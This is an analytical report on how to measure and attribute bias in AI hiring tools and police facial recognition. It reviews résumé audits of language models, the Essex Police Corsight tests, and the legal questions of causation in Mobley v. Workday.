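The experiment would find a preference for the more varied group if the résumés were weak and for the less varied group if they were strong, even though the employer's beliefs and standard are the same. The name affects the decision in both cases, but a researcher who used only one level of quality could be wrong about which group the employer generally favours.

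Bertrand and Mullainathan used résumés of two quality levels and found that those with white-sounding names received more callbacks at both levels. This suggests that the gap isn't limited to one level of quality, but even the stronger résumés received few callbacks, so the study provides little evidence about applicants whom most employers would want to interview.

For language models, the objection is a reason to be cautious about the apparent change since 2023. GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model that Gao and colleagues found to favour white names, and it is also the most lenient, accepting 91% of applicants. Its age or its leniency could explain the result. Leniency does not explain the differences among the later models very well, because the gap was close to zero both for a model that accepted 13% and for one that accepted 78%. To test whether leniency explains GPT-3.5-turbo's result, the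 researchers could tell it to accept only the best tenth of applicants and see whether it still favours white names.

### From a model's answer to an interview

Employers usually buy a product that extracts information from résumés, compares it with the job and displays some candidates above others, rather than a bare model that answers yes or no. Roy and colleagues therefore argue for auditing the whole configured system, including its prompts, screening rules and permissions. None of the audits described here tested the software at issue in the lawsuit against Workday.

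Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, come closer to testing a real product in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. Their method tests a type of ranking system common in recruitment software. The system turns each résumé and job description into a list of numbers and ranks candidates by how closely their résumé's list matches the job's. The method adds signals of sex, age, place of residence, language or disability to otherwise unchanged résumés and checks whether candidates move onto or off the shortlist. It includes both qualified and unqualified candidates, so it can detect undeserved promotion as well as undeserved rejection.

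In their example, the signals did not change scores or shortlists by more than the limits the researchers had set, but some measures of the ranking gave borderline results. One of these came from the neutral version, which contained no signal. A system can evidently fail a fairness check because its rankings are unstable, even when no protected attribute is involved.

If a language model writes both versions of a résumé, it may improve the wording of one while adding the signal, and the test will then measure writing quality. Yashwant and colleagues instruct the model to keep the qualifications the same, and they recommend using different models to write and judge the résumés in case a model prefers its own style.

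The last step is the recruiter's review. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and co-authors (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés with help from simulated AI systems that favoured particular races. According to Kitahara and Yamaguchi, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate. This is strong evidence that a human reviewer may fail to correct a biased system. But 90% is the highest rate observed, and participants would have made some of the same choices without the AI.

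Attributing part of an interview gap to a model requires knowing how much its recommendations change recruiters' decisions. As with mortgage software, an analyst can multiply the gap in recommendations by their effect on decisions. Suppose a model recommends one group 3 percentage points more often than an equally qualified group. If a recommendation raises an applicant's chance of an interview by 80 points, the model adds 2.4 points to the interview gap. If recruiters hardly use the recommendations and the effect is 5 points, the model adds only 0.15 points. The participants in Wilson's experiment seem to have been closer to the first case, and the admissions officers who saw one of two scores closer to the second.

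This calculation fails if recruiters treat the model's recommendations differently depending on the applicant's race, as mortgage underwriters did when they overruled rejections. An employer could measure the real effect with a randomised trial like the one in Dane County.

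## Live facial recognition in Essex: a controlled test against street statistics

The résumé audits tested language models away from the workplaces that might use them. Police in Essex, a county east of London, let researchers test the facial recognition system that officers use on the street. The force also publishes counts of alerts and arrests, so readers can compare what the test and the street statistics each show about a racial gap.

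### From the van to the stop

Essex Police park a van with cameras in a public place, such as a shopping street. Software compares every passing face with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. Jennings, the officer who authorises the deployments, lists who may be on it in *Equality impact assessment* (2026): people wanted by the courts, suspects, people under bail conditions or court orders, missing people, and people who pose or face a risk of harm. Each deployment has its own watchlist, with about 2,000 photographs on average.

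The software, made by the Israeli company Corsight, scores how similar two faces are and issues an alert if the score reaches the threshold, which has been 55 in every deployment. Under the force's policy (Essex Police, 2026), an officer then compares the images and decides whether to approach the person.

For each racial group,

expected alerts = listed passers-by × correct-match rate + unlisted passers-by × false-match rate

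The correct-match rate is how often the software recognises a person on the watchlist who walks past. The false-match rate is how often it mistakes an unlisted person for someone on the watchlist. Where the police park the van affects how many people of each group walk past, and the watchlist affects how many of those people are listed. Only the two rates describe the software, though lighting and photograph quality also affect them.

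The numbers in this table are invented. The false-match rate is 1 in 20,000 throughout.

| | Passers-by | Listed | Correct-match rate | Expected alerts | Alerts per 10,000 passers-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased software, Black | 20,000 | 20 | 50% | 11 | 5.5 |
| Unbiased software, white | 80,000 | 40 | 50% | 24 | 3.0 |
| Biased software, Black | 20,000 | 10 | 60% | 7 | 3.5 |
| Biased software, white | 80,000 | 48 | 50% | 28 | 3.5 |

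Suppose officers stop everyone who triggers an alert. With the unbiased software, they stop Black passers-by almost twice as often as white ones, because a larger share of Black passers-by are on the watchlist. But they stop both groups equally often with the biased software, because the shorter list of Black suspects offsets the higher correct-match rate. Someone who looked only at stop rates would therefore conclude that the wrong software was biased.

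### Actors on the watchlist

The correct-match rate cannot be calculated from street records, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised. Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge avoided this problem by putting people they had recruited on a watchlist. In February 2025, 188 actors of different ages, sexes and ethnicities walked past working police cameras in Chelmsford.

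*Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence* (2026) found that the system correctly identified 50.7% of people on the watchlist at a threshold of 55, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The system recognised men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than those from other ethnic groups. Jennings says it correctly identified about ten more people out of every 100 Black people than out of every 100 white people.

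The researchers knew who was on the watchlist and who walked past, so neither the police's choice of suspects nor the van's location can explain the gap. However, the effective sample is smaller than the 2,251 observations suggest, because each actor accounted for about 12 of them, and repeated walks by one person reveal little about how the software treats other people. Only about a quarter of the observations were of Black participants.

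### A second test with a different verdict

The National Physical Laboratory, the government's measurement laboratory, tested the same company's software on video from 2022, in which 401 recruited people made 3,988 walks past police cameras in London and Cardiff. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a correct-match rate of 89% at a threshold of 55.

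| Group | People | Correct-match rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 111 | 90.8% | 1.5 |
| Asian | 98 | 90.7% | 1.7 |
| White | 168 | 87.6% | 1.5 |
| Black men | 51 | 94.3% | 1.4 |
| White men | 86 | 86.5% | 2.1 |

The laboratory found no statistically significant difference by ethnicity, or by ethnicity and sex combined. But the gap between Black and white participants is 3.2 points, with a standard error of √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.1. This gives a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +7, which is compatible with no gap and with a gap of seven points in the direction that Cambridge found. Black and white men differ by 7.8 points, with an interval of roughly 3 to 13. That interval excludes zero, but these two groups had the highest and lowest rates of the six, and picking out the extremes exaggerates a difference.

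At a threshold of 40, the gap between Black and white participants was again 3.2 points (97.4% against 94.2%). But this time the differences by ethnicity were statistically significant, because results varied less from person to person.

Part of the gap may also come from the weather or the street. The correct-match rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus, and more of the Black participants came on the Piccadilly day. The laboratory acknowledges that this contributed to the differences between groups.

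The Chelmsford test recognised half its participants and the laboratory's test nearly nine in ten, although both used a threshold of 55. Watchlist size is an unlikely reason, since the laboratory expects it to have little effect on correct matches and its own list held about 180,000 photographs. Different conditions are a better explanation. The laboratory's video was shot on bright summer days, its participants had been told not to look down at their phones as they approached, and their watchlist photographs were taken to police standards on the same day. The Chelmsford actors walked past different cameras in winter.

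Better conditions could also shrink the racial gap. Suppose similarity scores follow a bell curve, and Black participants score on average a quarter of a standard deviation higher than white participants. If the software recognises 50% of white participants, it will recognise 60% of Black participants. If better conditions raise the figure for white participants to 89%, the figure for Black participants will rise to 93%, so the gap falls from ten points to four with the same software. The laboratory's data fit this model only partly, because the gap should have widened as the threshold rose, but it stayed at three or four points at thresholds from 40 to 63.

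In November 2025, the county's Data Ethics Committee sensibly advised the police not to ignore either study and suggested asking both teams together why their results differed (ecda, *Data Ethics Committee minutes*, 2025).

### The pause and the return

Essex Police stopped using the system on 26 August 2025, but the public learned of this only in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, published an audit. The reason for the pause is not entirely clear. Jennings links it both to three false alerts in the nine days before and to the Cambridge findings, but a spokesperson quoted in Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* mentioned only the potential bias.

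Corsight then adjusted its algorithm and told the force that it had reduced the disparity in correct matches. At the same time, the system began to require sharper live images and to reject watchlist photographs with faces less than 100 pixels wide. Jennings gives no figures for the disparity after the update. He dates the laboratory's testing to May 2025, so both studies seem to describe the older software.

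Essex Police blame poor photographs for all four of their recorded false alerts, and say on their website that the matching process itself did not fail. But according to Jennings, two of the photographs were of low quality and a third was reasonable. The fourth file was more than twice the recommended size, though it showed a missing child in profile. The software gave the wrong person a score of 75 in that case, high enough to trigger an alert at any threshold under discussion.

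Deployments resumed in April 2026. In May, Essex Police published an account of the two studies, *Live Facial Recognition*, in which it said it was confident that a threshold of 55 was equitable. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests no false matches* gives results for the first 22 deployments after the pause.

| | Before the pause | After the pause |
|---|---|---|
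| Deployments | 76 | 22 |
| Faces scanned | 2,586,230 | 353,000 |
| Correct alerts | 350 | 173 |
| False alerts | 4 | 0 |
| Arrests | 120 | 57 |

The absence of false alerts is weak evidence that the update worked. At the old rate, scanning 353,000 faces would produce about half a false alert on average, and none 58% of the time. Also, 30 of the 173 alerts led to no intervention, so officers presumably never confirmed those people's identities in person.

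Correct alerts became 3.6 times as common per face. The software may have become better at recognising people, or more people on the watchlist may have walked past. The totals don't show which, and they are themselves uncertain. The force's website gives 108,000 faces for the 76 earlier deployments, not 2.6 million.

Essex Police also say that data from earlier deployments show no demographic disparity after an alert, intervention or arrest. This may well be true, but the comparison includes only people who had already triggered an alert, so it cannot show whether some groups are more likely to trigger one. To estimate that difference from street data, the force would need to know how many people from each group were on the watchlist, and it does not routinely collect that information.

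### What seven false alerts can reveal

The Cambridge report contains evidence that the algorithm falsely identified Black people disproportionately, though it calls the finding suggestive rather than conclusive. In a passage quoted in Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*, the report says that four of the six false matches involved Black people, who made up 536 of the 2,251 observations, and that the imbalance was "unlikely to be due to chance alone". The May account nevertheless says that neither study "found evidence that the algorithm disproportionately or excessively falsely identifies individuals".

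That caution is right. The false-match rates were 4 in 536 for Black participants (0.75%) and 2 in 1,715 for everyone else (0.12%). If every observation carried the same risk, at least four of the six false matches would involve Black participants only about 3% of the time. But the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from just under 1 to about 70, and it would be wider if one participant had caused several of the false matches.

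At a threshold of 55, the laboratory's test produced seven false alerts from three people: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The published averages imply that the woman accounted for five of the seven. The laboratory concluded that there were too few false alerts to reveal a difference between groups, so the result does not show that the groups were treated alike.

A short calculation shows how little the test could have revealed. Among the 111 Black and 168 white participants, two people triggered false alerts, and both were Black. No more unequal result was possible with two people, yet chance would produce it

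(111 ÷ 279) × (110 ÷ 278) = 16%

of the time. For a significant difference, at least four Black participants and no white ones would have had to trigger false alerts. To have an 80% chance of seeing that, about 5% of Black people would have to be prone to false alerts and no white people at all. A gap of one person in 20 against none could easily have gone unseen.

Lower thresholds produce more false alerts and therefore more evidence. These are the laboratory's results with its list of 180,000 photographs:

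| Threshold | False alerts | Black false-match rate | White false-match rate | Significant variation between groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 3.52% | 0.12% | Yes |
| 50 | 21 | 1.71% | 0.00% | Yes |
| 55 | 7 | 0.54% | 0.00% | No |
| 60 | 2 | 0.18% | 0.00% | No |

At a threshold of 40, the false alert rate was 10.2% for Black women and 0.2% for white women. A watchlist can cause differences like this if it contains many people from one group, because other members of that group are then more likely to resemble someone on it. But the laboratory used about 30,000 photographs of each sex from each of the three ethnic groups, so an unbalanced list does not explain its results. This is fairly strong evidence that the software itself confuses Black faces more often. Raising the threshold to 55 makes false alerts rarer, but nothing in the table suggests that it makes them equally rare for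 every group.

Under the laboratory's criteria, a system counts as equitable if the differences between groups are either not statistically significant or too small to matter to the people affected. The first condition is easier to meet with a weaker test, so the software would have been more likely to pass if the laboratory had recruited 100 people instead of 401.

The second condition is more useful, and it helps the police, because false alerts fall in proportion to the length of the watchlist. With 1,800 photographs and a threshold of 50, the laboratory results imply a false alert for about 1 in 3,700 Black women who walk past, well within the national guideline of 1 in 1,000. The risk to any one person can therefore be small even when the relative gap is large. The risk seems to be smaller still on the street. The laboratory's overall rate at a threshold of 55 implies about 50 false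 alerts in the force's first 2.6 million scans, but officers recorded four. Excluding the woman who caused five of the seven laboratory alerts would lower the prediction to about 14.

### The Metropolitan Police

London's Metropolitan Police, who use software from another company, NEC, rely on a similar argument. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) quotes the force as saying that its algorithm has settings with "no statistical significance between demographic performances". This claim is hard to assess without the number of false alerts behind it. If the threshold is high enough to eliminate false alerts in a test, the test will always show no demographic difference in them, as happened with Corsight's software at a threshold of 63.

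The settings also do not transfer between products. Biometric Update reports that Essex Police once planned to use a threshold of at least 0.6 to treat groups equally, a figure from the laboratory's test of the NEC software.

A police force could instead publish its false alerts by ethnicity, but readers couldn't compare false-match rates without also knowing the ethnic mix of the people who walked past. Suppose six of a force's ten false alerts in a year involve Black people. The rates are equal if 60% of passers-by are Black, but if only 20% are, the rate for Black people is six times the rate for everyone else. The police could get a rough estimate of the mix by having observers count a sample of the crowd by ethnicity.

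London Assembly member Garbett (2026) argues more broadly, in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, that the police use the technology disproportionately against Black people and other ethnic minorities. That could be true even if the software were perfect, because the police choose the locations and the watchlists. The Met therefore cannot rebut this complaint with its claim about the algorithm, and evidence for the complaint would not show a fault in the algorithm.

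### Is it a harm to be recognised more often?

The Cambridge gap in correct matches concerns people the police were looking for, so some people may see no injustice in it. Someone wanted by a court has no right to go unnoticed, and a correct match does not lead officers to stop the wrong person. On this view, the problem is that the system misses too many white suspects. A missing child benefits from being recognised, so the gap disadvantages missing white children.

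Bland takes a different view in Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. He points out that an offender who passes the cameras is more likely to be identified if he is Black, and says this "warrants further investigation". Two people wanted for the same offence should face the same chance of arrest. Unequal chances would also distort arrest records, which can then make one group look more criminal, as in the COMPAS dispute. Some suspects on a watchlist will be innocent.

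For suspects, Bland's objection seems the stronger one to me. The police may be entitled to arrest each person they find and still be enforcing the law unequally. The Cambridge report suggested a threshold below 55, which would identify more people and might narrow the gap in correct matches. But in the laboratory's test, lowering the threshold from 55 to 50 tripled the false-match rate for Black participants and left the rate for white participants at zero. A lower threshold could therefore treat suspects more equally while causing more innocent Black people to be stopped by mistake.

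Paul Taylor, the national policing chief scientific adviser, advised Essex Police not to set the threshold below 50 except in exceptional circumstances. He said a threshold of 51 would raise correct identifications by 1.7 percentage points and false alarms by 0.23 points, which was not necessarily worthwhile. The first increase is larger, but it applies to far fewer people. The 350 correct alerts before the pause suggest that between 390 and 690 listed people had walked past, depending on which study's correct-match rate is right. An extra 1.7% of them is about 7 to 12 people. The 0.23-point increase applies to 2.6 million faces and a list of 180,000 photographs. Scaled down to a list of 2,000, it amounts to about 66 more false alarms, though the street record suggests that this is too high. To work out who would gain and who would lose, the force would need the ethnicity of both the additional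 people correctly identified and those wrongly flagged.

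## Mobley v. Workday: what the law asks a claimant to separate

Job applicants who suspect they lost an interview because of software rarely get the kind of access that Essex Police gave researchers to test its cameras. If they sue, they have to build their case from records that employers and software companies hold. US law also requires them to show that a particular part of the hiring process caused the gap between groups. *Mobley v. Workday*, a closely watched case about AI in hiring, is largely a dispute over how to show this. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

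### The particular-practice rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Under its section on disparate impact, published in the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (1964), a case can have three steps:

1. The claimant shows that the employer "uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact".
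2. The employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt.

Suppose a woman sues the lift company over its software. She first has to show that the software lowered women's interview rate, since the recruiters could have caused the whole gap. The company then has to show that marking down employment breaks helps it pick good technicians; she doesn't have to show that the practice is unreasonable. If the company succeeds, she can point to the equally accurate version of the software that ignores breaks.

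A claimant who challenges several practices must show that each one causes a disparity. However, if the elements of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", a court may treat the whole process as a single practice. This might apply when a manager reads an application, talks to the applicant and forms an overall impression without taking notes. Software should usually be easier to separate from the rest of the process because it can store a score for every applicant. If nobody kept the scores, a claimant would have a good argument for treating the process as a single practice.

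Title VII also forbids employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex, so an employer who wants to fix a biased test has to change the test, or how it is used, for everyone.

### Connecticut v. Teal

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) shows why it matters which practice a claimant challenges. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of a Connecticut welfare agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To keep the job, they first had to pass a written exam, and all four failed. They sued in April 1979, arguing that the exam excluded Black candidates disproportionately and did not measure skills the job required.

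More than a year later, about a month before the trial, the state chose 46 people from those who had passed. It considered their past work, their supervisors' recommendations and their seniority, and then applied what an appeals court called an affirmative action programme. The results for Black and white candidates were:

| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio, Black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
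| Passed the exam | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, among all candidates | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

A group's overall rate is its pass rate times its promotion rate among those who passed, so the ratios multiply as well:

overall ratio = exam ratio × promotion ratio = 0.681 × 2.490 = 1.696

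The exam ratio is below four-fifths, but the second stage more than offset that gap. If the state had promoted the same share of Black and white candidates who passed, Black candidates would have received about five of the 46 places instead of 11, and the overall ratio would have been 0.68.

The state argued that the overall result was a complete defence. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, because Title VII protects "any individual" from losing opportunities. Promoting other Black candidates did not help the four who failed the exam and never reached the second stage. The state still had to show that the exam measured skills relevant to the job.

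Justice Powell, dissenting, objected that the four had used group figures to prove their case, so the state should be able to answer with group figures. Black candidates had done better overall, and he thought that finding a disparate impact against them ignored reality. Powell was right about the process as a whole, but the majority's approach is better for finding causes because a total can hide two large opposing effects, as Bickel and colleagues warned about Berkeley's departments.

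Several small gaps can also multiply into a large one. The lift company's software shortlisted 31% of men and 25% of women, a ratio of 0.81. The recruiters then reduced those shares to 30% and 21%. If they only removed applicants and added none, they kept 97% of the shortlisted men and 84% of the shortlisted women, a ratio of 0.87. The ratio at each stage is above the four-fifths threshold, but the overall ratio of 0.70 is below it. A claimant could still challenge both stages, because with 1,000 male and 400 female applicants each gap is too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

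### How the case developed

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer rejected him. He complained to the EEOC in June 2021, and the agency dismissed his charge in November 2022. He sued Workday on 21 February 2023, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025).

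Mobley's first complaint failed in January 2024, partly because it did not identify a cause. According to the law firm Proskauer (2024), the federal court in San Francisco found that his experience alone could not show a broad disparity caused by a specific practice. It was also unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory". The court allowed him to file another complaint.

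His second complaint partly succeeded that July, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated to its tools the traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. By contrast, she reasoned, a company that makes spreadsheet software is not responsible if an employer uses it to sort applicants by age and then refuses to interview the older ones. So Workday's liability depends partly on whether its software contributes anything beyond the criteria the employer chose. She rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate.

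In May 2025, Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age claim together. The group covers those who have applied since 24 September 2020 if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was something other than a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected them automatically. More than 15,000 people have joined.

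In the order, Lin considered only whether the applicants' claims had enough in common, not whether the software discriminates. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard as a "low bar". Press reports of the order often repeat that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using Workday. That is Workday's own rough figure for rejections through its platform, so it includes applications from people whom no AI feature scored.

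In March 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. She also dismissed the disability claim of an applicant with cancer and asthma. Bussing notes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that nothing in the complaint explained how screening software could have detected either condition. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

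In June, Lin allowed a disability claim with a clearer causal path to proceed. The applicants now allege that the software uses "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment history (Insurance Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). The lift company's software disadvantages disabled applicants in the same way. Lin also allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly runs the tools from its headquarters there. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

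On 14 September 2026, the applicants asked Lin to certify the lawsuit as a class action. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group, which would leave its members to sue individually. A hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027.

### Each side's explanation

The applicants allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, so the software may learn to prefer people who resemble current staff. They also question whether a person read applications that were rejected within hours. They argue that Mobley's résumé could have signalled his race because it lists Morehouse, a historically Black college. Workday disputes the claim about training, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

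Workday's November filings call it "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026)). The company says recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject. It also says that the applicants have combined three different features:

- Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".
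- Spotlight measures how well an application matches a posting.
- Fetch finds past applicants whom a recruiter might want to consider for a new job.

According to Workday, two different companies built these features and trained them on different data, and each employer chooses which to switch on. This is a strong argument under the particular-practice rule. Fetch brings people back into consideration, while a "low" label may discourage a recruiter, so the two could affect older applicants in opposite ways. Separate figures for each feature would be much more informative than one figure for "Workday's AI".

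The argument that recruiters make the decisions is weaker, because a decision can have more than one cause. If a recruiter has time to read only the applications labelled "strong", the label helps determine who gets an interview even though the recruiter makes every choice. But a recruiter can ignore a "low" label, whereas Connecticut's exam excluded everyone who failed it, so the applicants need evidence of what recruiters did with the labels. Lin has not decided how much of any disparity comes from employers' preferences and how much from Workday's algorithms.

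Workday also says its technology "looks only at job qualifications". That is relevant to disparate treatment, but it doesn't rebut a disparate impact claim. Lin noted that applicants don't have to prove they were qualified to establish the first step of such a claim. Their qualifications could still affect a claim for damages.

Mobley's long run of rejections is weaker evidence than it sounds. The applicants, citing a Workday witness, say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications, or 7.6%. If every application had that chance, 100 rejections in a row would happen to about one person in 2,700:

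(1 − 0.076)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004

But chances vary a great deal between people and jobs. Someone with a 2% chance of avoiding rejection each time would have a 13% probability of 100 straight rejections, with or without biased software. A fast rejection is also ambiguous, because it could come from an AI score or from a rule the employer set, such as rejecting anyone without a required licence.

The most serious weakness Workday alleges is that the applicants' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday also says the expert did not analyse age, because the data the applicants obtained from it did not include age. Lin's 2025 order lists what a claimant must prove in an age case: a significant disparity, a specific practice and a causal link between them. If Workday's description is accurate, the applicants still need evidence of the disparity and the causal link.

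The applicants may struggle to get this evidence. In May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, ruling that attorney-client privilege protected it because Workday's lawyers had curated it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The applicants therefore cannot check Workday's public statement that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they "do not harm protected groups", though the ruling doesn't suggest that the results were bad.

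### 112 employers and nearly 500 others

Workday says that in their sworn statements the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the challenged features and from nearly 500 that had not. If the features caused the rejections, one might expect applicants to do better with employers that had not enabled them.

This weakens the inference the applicants drew from their own experience. If someone gets a hundred rejections from employers that don't use the AI features, a hundred rejections from employers that do are not much evidence against the software.

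However, the comparison is poor evidence that the software has no effect. The applicants joined the lawsuit because employers kept rejecting them, so their statements would mostly describe rejections whatever the software did.

Even a fair sample of applicants might not reveal a large effect. Suppose someone applies once to each of 500 employers without the features and 112 employers with them. The chance of an offer is 7.6% at each employer in the first group, and the software halves it to 3.8% in the second. The person can expect about 38 offers from the first group and four from the second. About 92% of the first group and 96% of the second would reject the person or not reply. With so few applications, chance could easily explain that difference.

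The comparison also leaves out younger applicants. A claim of age discrimination concerns the gap between older and younger people, so the relevant calculation is

effect on the gap = (younger − older, with the feature) − (younger − older, without it)

where each term is an interview rate. Suppose the software raises younger applicants' interview rate from 10% to 13% at employers that add interview slots, and leaves older applicants' rate at 8%. Older applicants would report the same results from both kinds of employer, yet the software would have widened the gap from two points to five.

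Employers that enabled a feature may differ from those that didn't in size, industry or how many people apply for each job. An employer may also have enabled it after an applicant applied, or left it off for that job. Treating the feature as on in those cases would make the two groups of employers look more alike than they are.

### Designs that would answer the question

Workday hosts the application data, and its lawyers have confirmed that, with customers' consent, it can look up the label Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant. An analyst with these records could compare the labels of older and younger applicants within each job posting, then average the differences across postings. Pooling all employers first would risk repeating the Berkeley admissions mistake, because older people may apply more often for jobs where few applicants get a good label.

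The records would need a measure of age. Lin suggested using graduation year or length of work experience as a substitute. Workday said some applicants left out such details, so the analysis would miss or misclassify people who hide their age. That could matter if they hide it because they expect discrimination.

To find out why the labels differ, the analyst could rescore stored applications using the version of the software that originally scored them, once as submitted and once with the graduation year and oldest jobs removed. If the software gives repeatable results, any change in the labels would have to come from removing those details. This resembles a résumé experiment but uses real applications and the product at issue. It would not show how recruiters responded to the labels.

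If the software keeps a finer score behind each label, the analyst could compare applicants just above and just below the line between "fair" and "good", who have almost identical scores but different labels. For example, if 12% of those just above the line get interviews and 8% of those just below it do, the better label adds four percentage points. The analyst could then multiply this effect by the gap in labels between the two age groups, as with the mortgage software, to get the label's contribution to the interview gap, provided the effect is similar for both age groups and for people far from the line.

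Another design would compare the same employers before and after they switched a feature on. The invented figures below show the gap in interview rates between younger and older applicants.

| Employers | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched the feature on | 2.0 points | 4.0 points | +2.0 |
| Never switched it on | 4.0 points | 4.5 points | +0.5 |

The feature's estimated effect is 1.5 points, which is how much more the gap grew at employers that switched it on than at those that didn't. The later period alone would make the feature seem harmless, because employers without it have the larger gap. As in the Kentucky and Allegheny County studies, the estimate could be wrong if something else changed at the same time, such as a graduate recruitment drive at the employers that switched the feature on.

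The most convincing design would be a trial like the one in Dane County. For new job postings, an employer could hide the labels from recruiters in a random half of cases and compare the age gaps in the two halves. This would measure the effect of the current software at employers willing to take part. For past decisions, the applicants would still need the stored records.

### New York City's bias audits

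Requiring employers to publish bias audits might seem to spare claimants much of this work. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and to notify candidates. Under the city's rules, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median instead of the selection rate.

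Measuring a gap at the median can be misleading. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 55% of the men and 45% of the women score above the median. The published ratio is 0.82, just above four-fifths. If the scores in each group follow bell curves with the same spread, and the employer interviews the top tenth of applicants, it will interview about 12.2% of the men and 7.8% of the women, a ratio of 0.64.

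The audit also doesn't cover age or disability, the basis of two of the claims against Workday. For race and sex, it describes the tool's output without comparing it to results from another tool or from recruiters working alone. Pooling data from several employers could also hide gaps that favor different groups in different jobs. Sellers mentions Stanford research that found a tool can pass an overall audit and still systematically screen some people out.

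These ratios can still be useful, because an unexpectedly low one gives a claimant or regulator a reason to ask for the underlying records. But this depends on employers publishing the ratios. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement had been "ineffective" between July 2023 and June 2025. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, the audit criticised the responsible department for misrouting complaints and reviewing published bias audits superficially. The department agreed to carry out most of the recommendations.

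Weak enforcement makes the published ratios harder to interpret. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and those that expect a bad ratio have a reason to decide it doesn't. The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so the fines could add up, but only if the city detects the unlawful use. Until compliance is high, the published audits are likely to make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

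### Federal retreat and new state laws

Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement lower priority. The EEOC had backed Mobley earlier in his case, but future claimants may not get that help. The order does not repeal Title VII, so private lawsuits such as Mobley's can continue. Since these claimants can't rely on a federal investigation to collect evidence, rulings about which records they can obtain become more important.

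Some states have gone the other way. An Illinois law in force since 1 January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a new law signed on 14 May 2026. Mills says the new law requires developers and users of high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination, but that was the 2024 act's standard, so the description may be out of date.

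Connecticut's law, signed on 27 May 2026, deals more directly with attribution. Since 1 October, an employer there cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying that it used an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing, but testing doesn't guarantee protection. Claimants apparently still have to show that discrimination occurred.

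The Connecticut law covers a tool only if its output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, meaning it "meaningfully alters" the outcome. Whether it does is a causal question, and the admissions experiment with two scores shows that such questions can be hard to answer even with thousands of applicants. An employer that has never compared decisions made with and without its software has little basis for saying whether the law applies.
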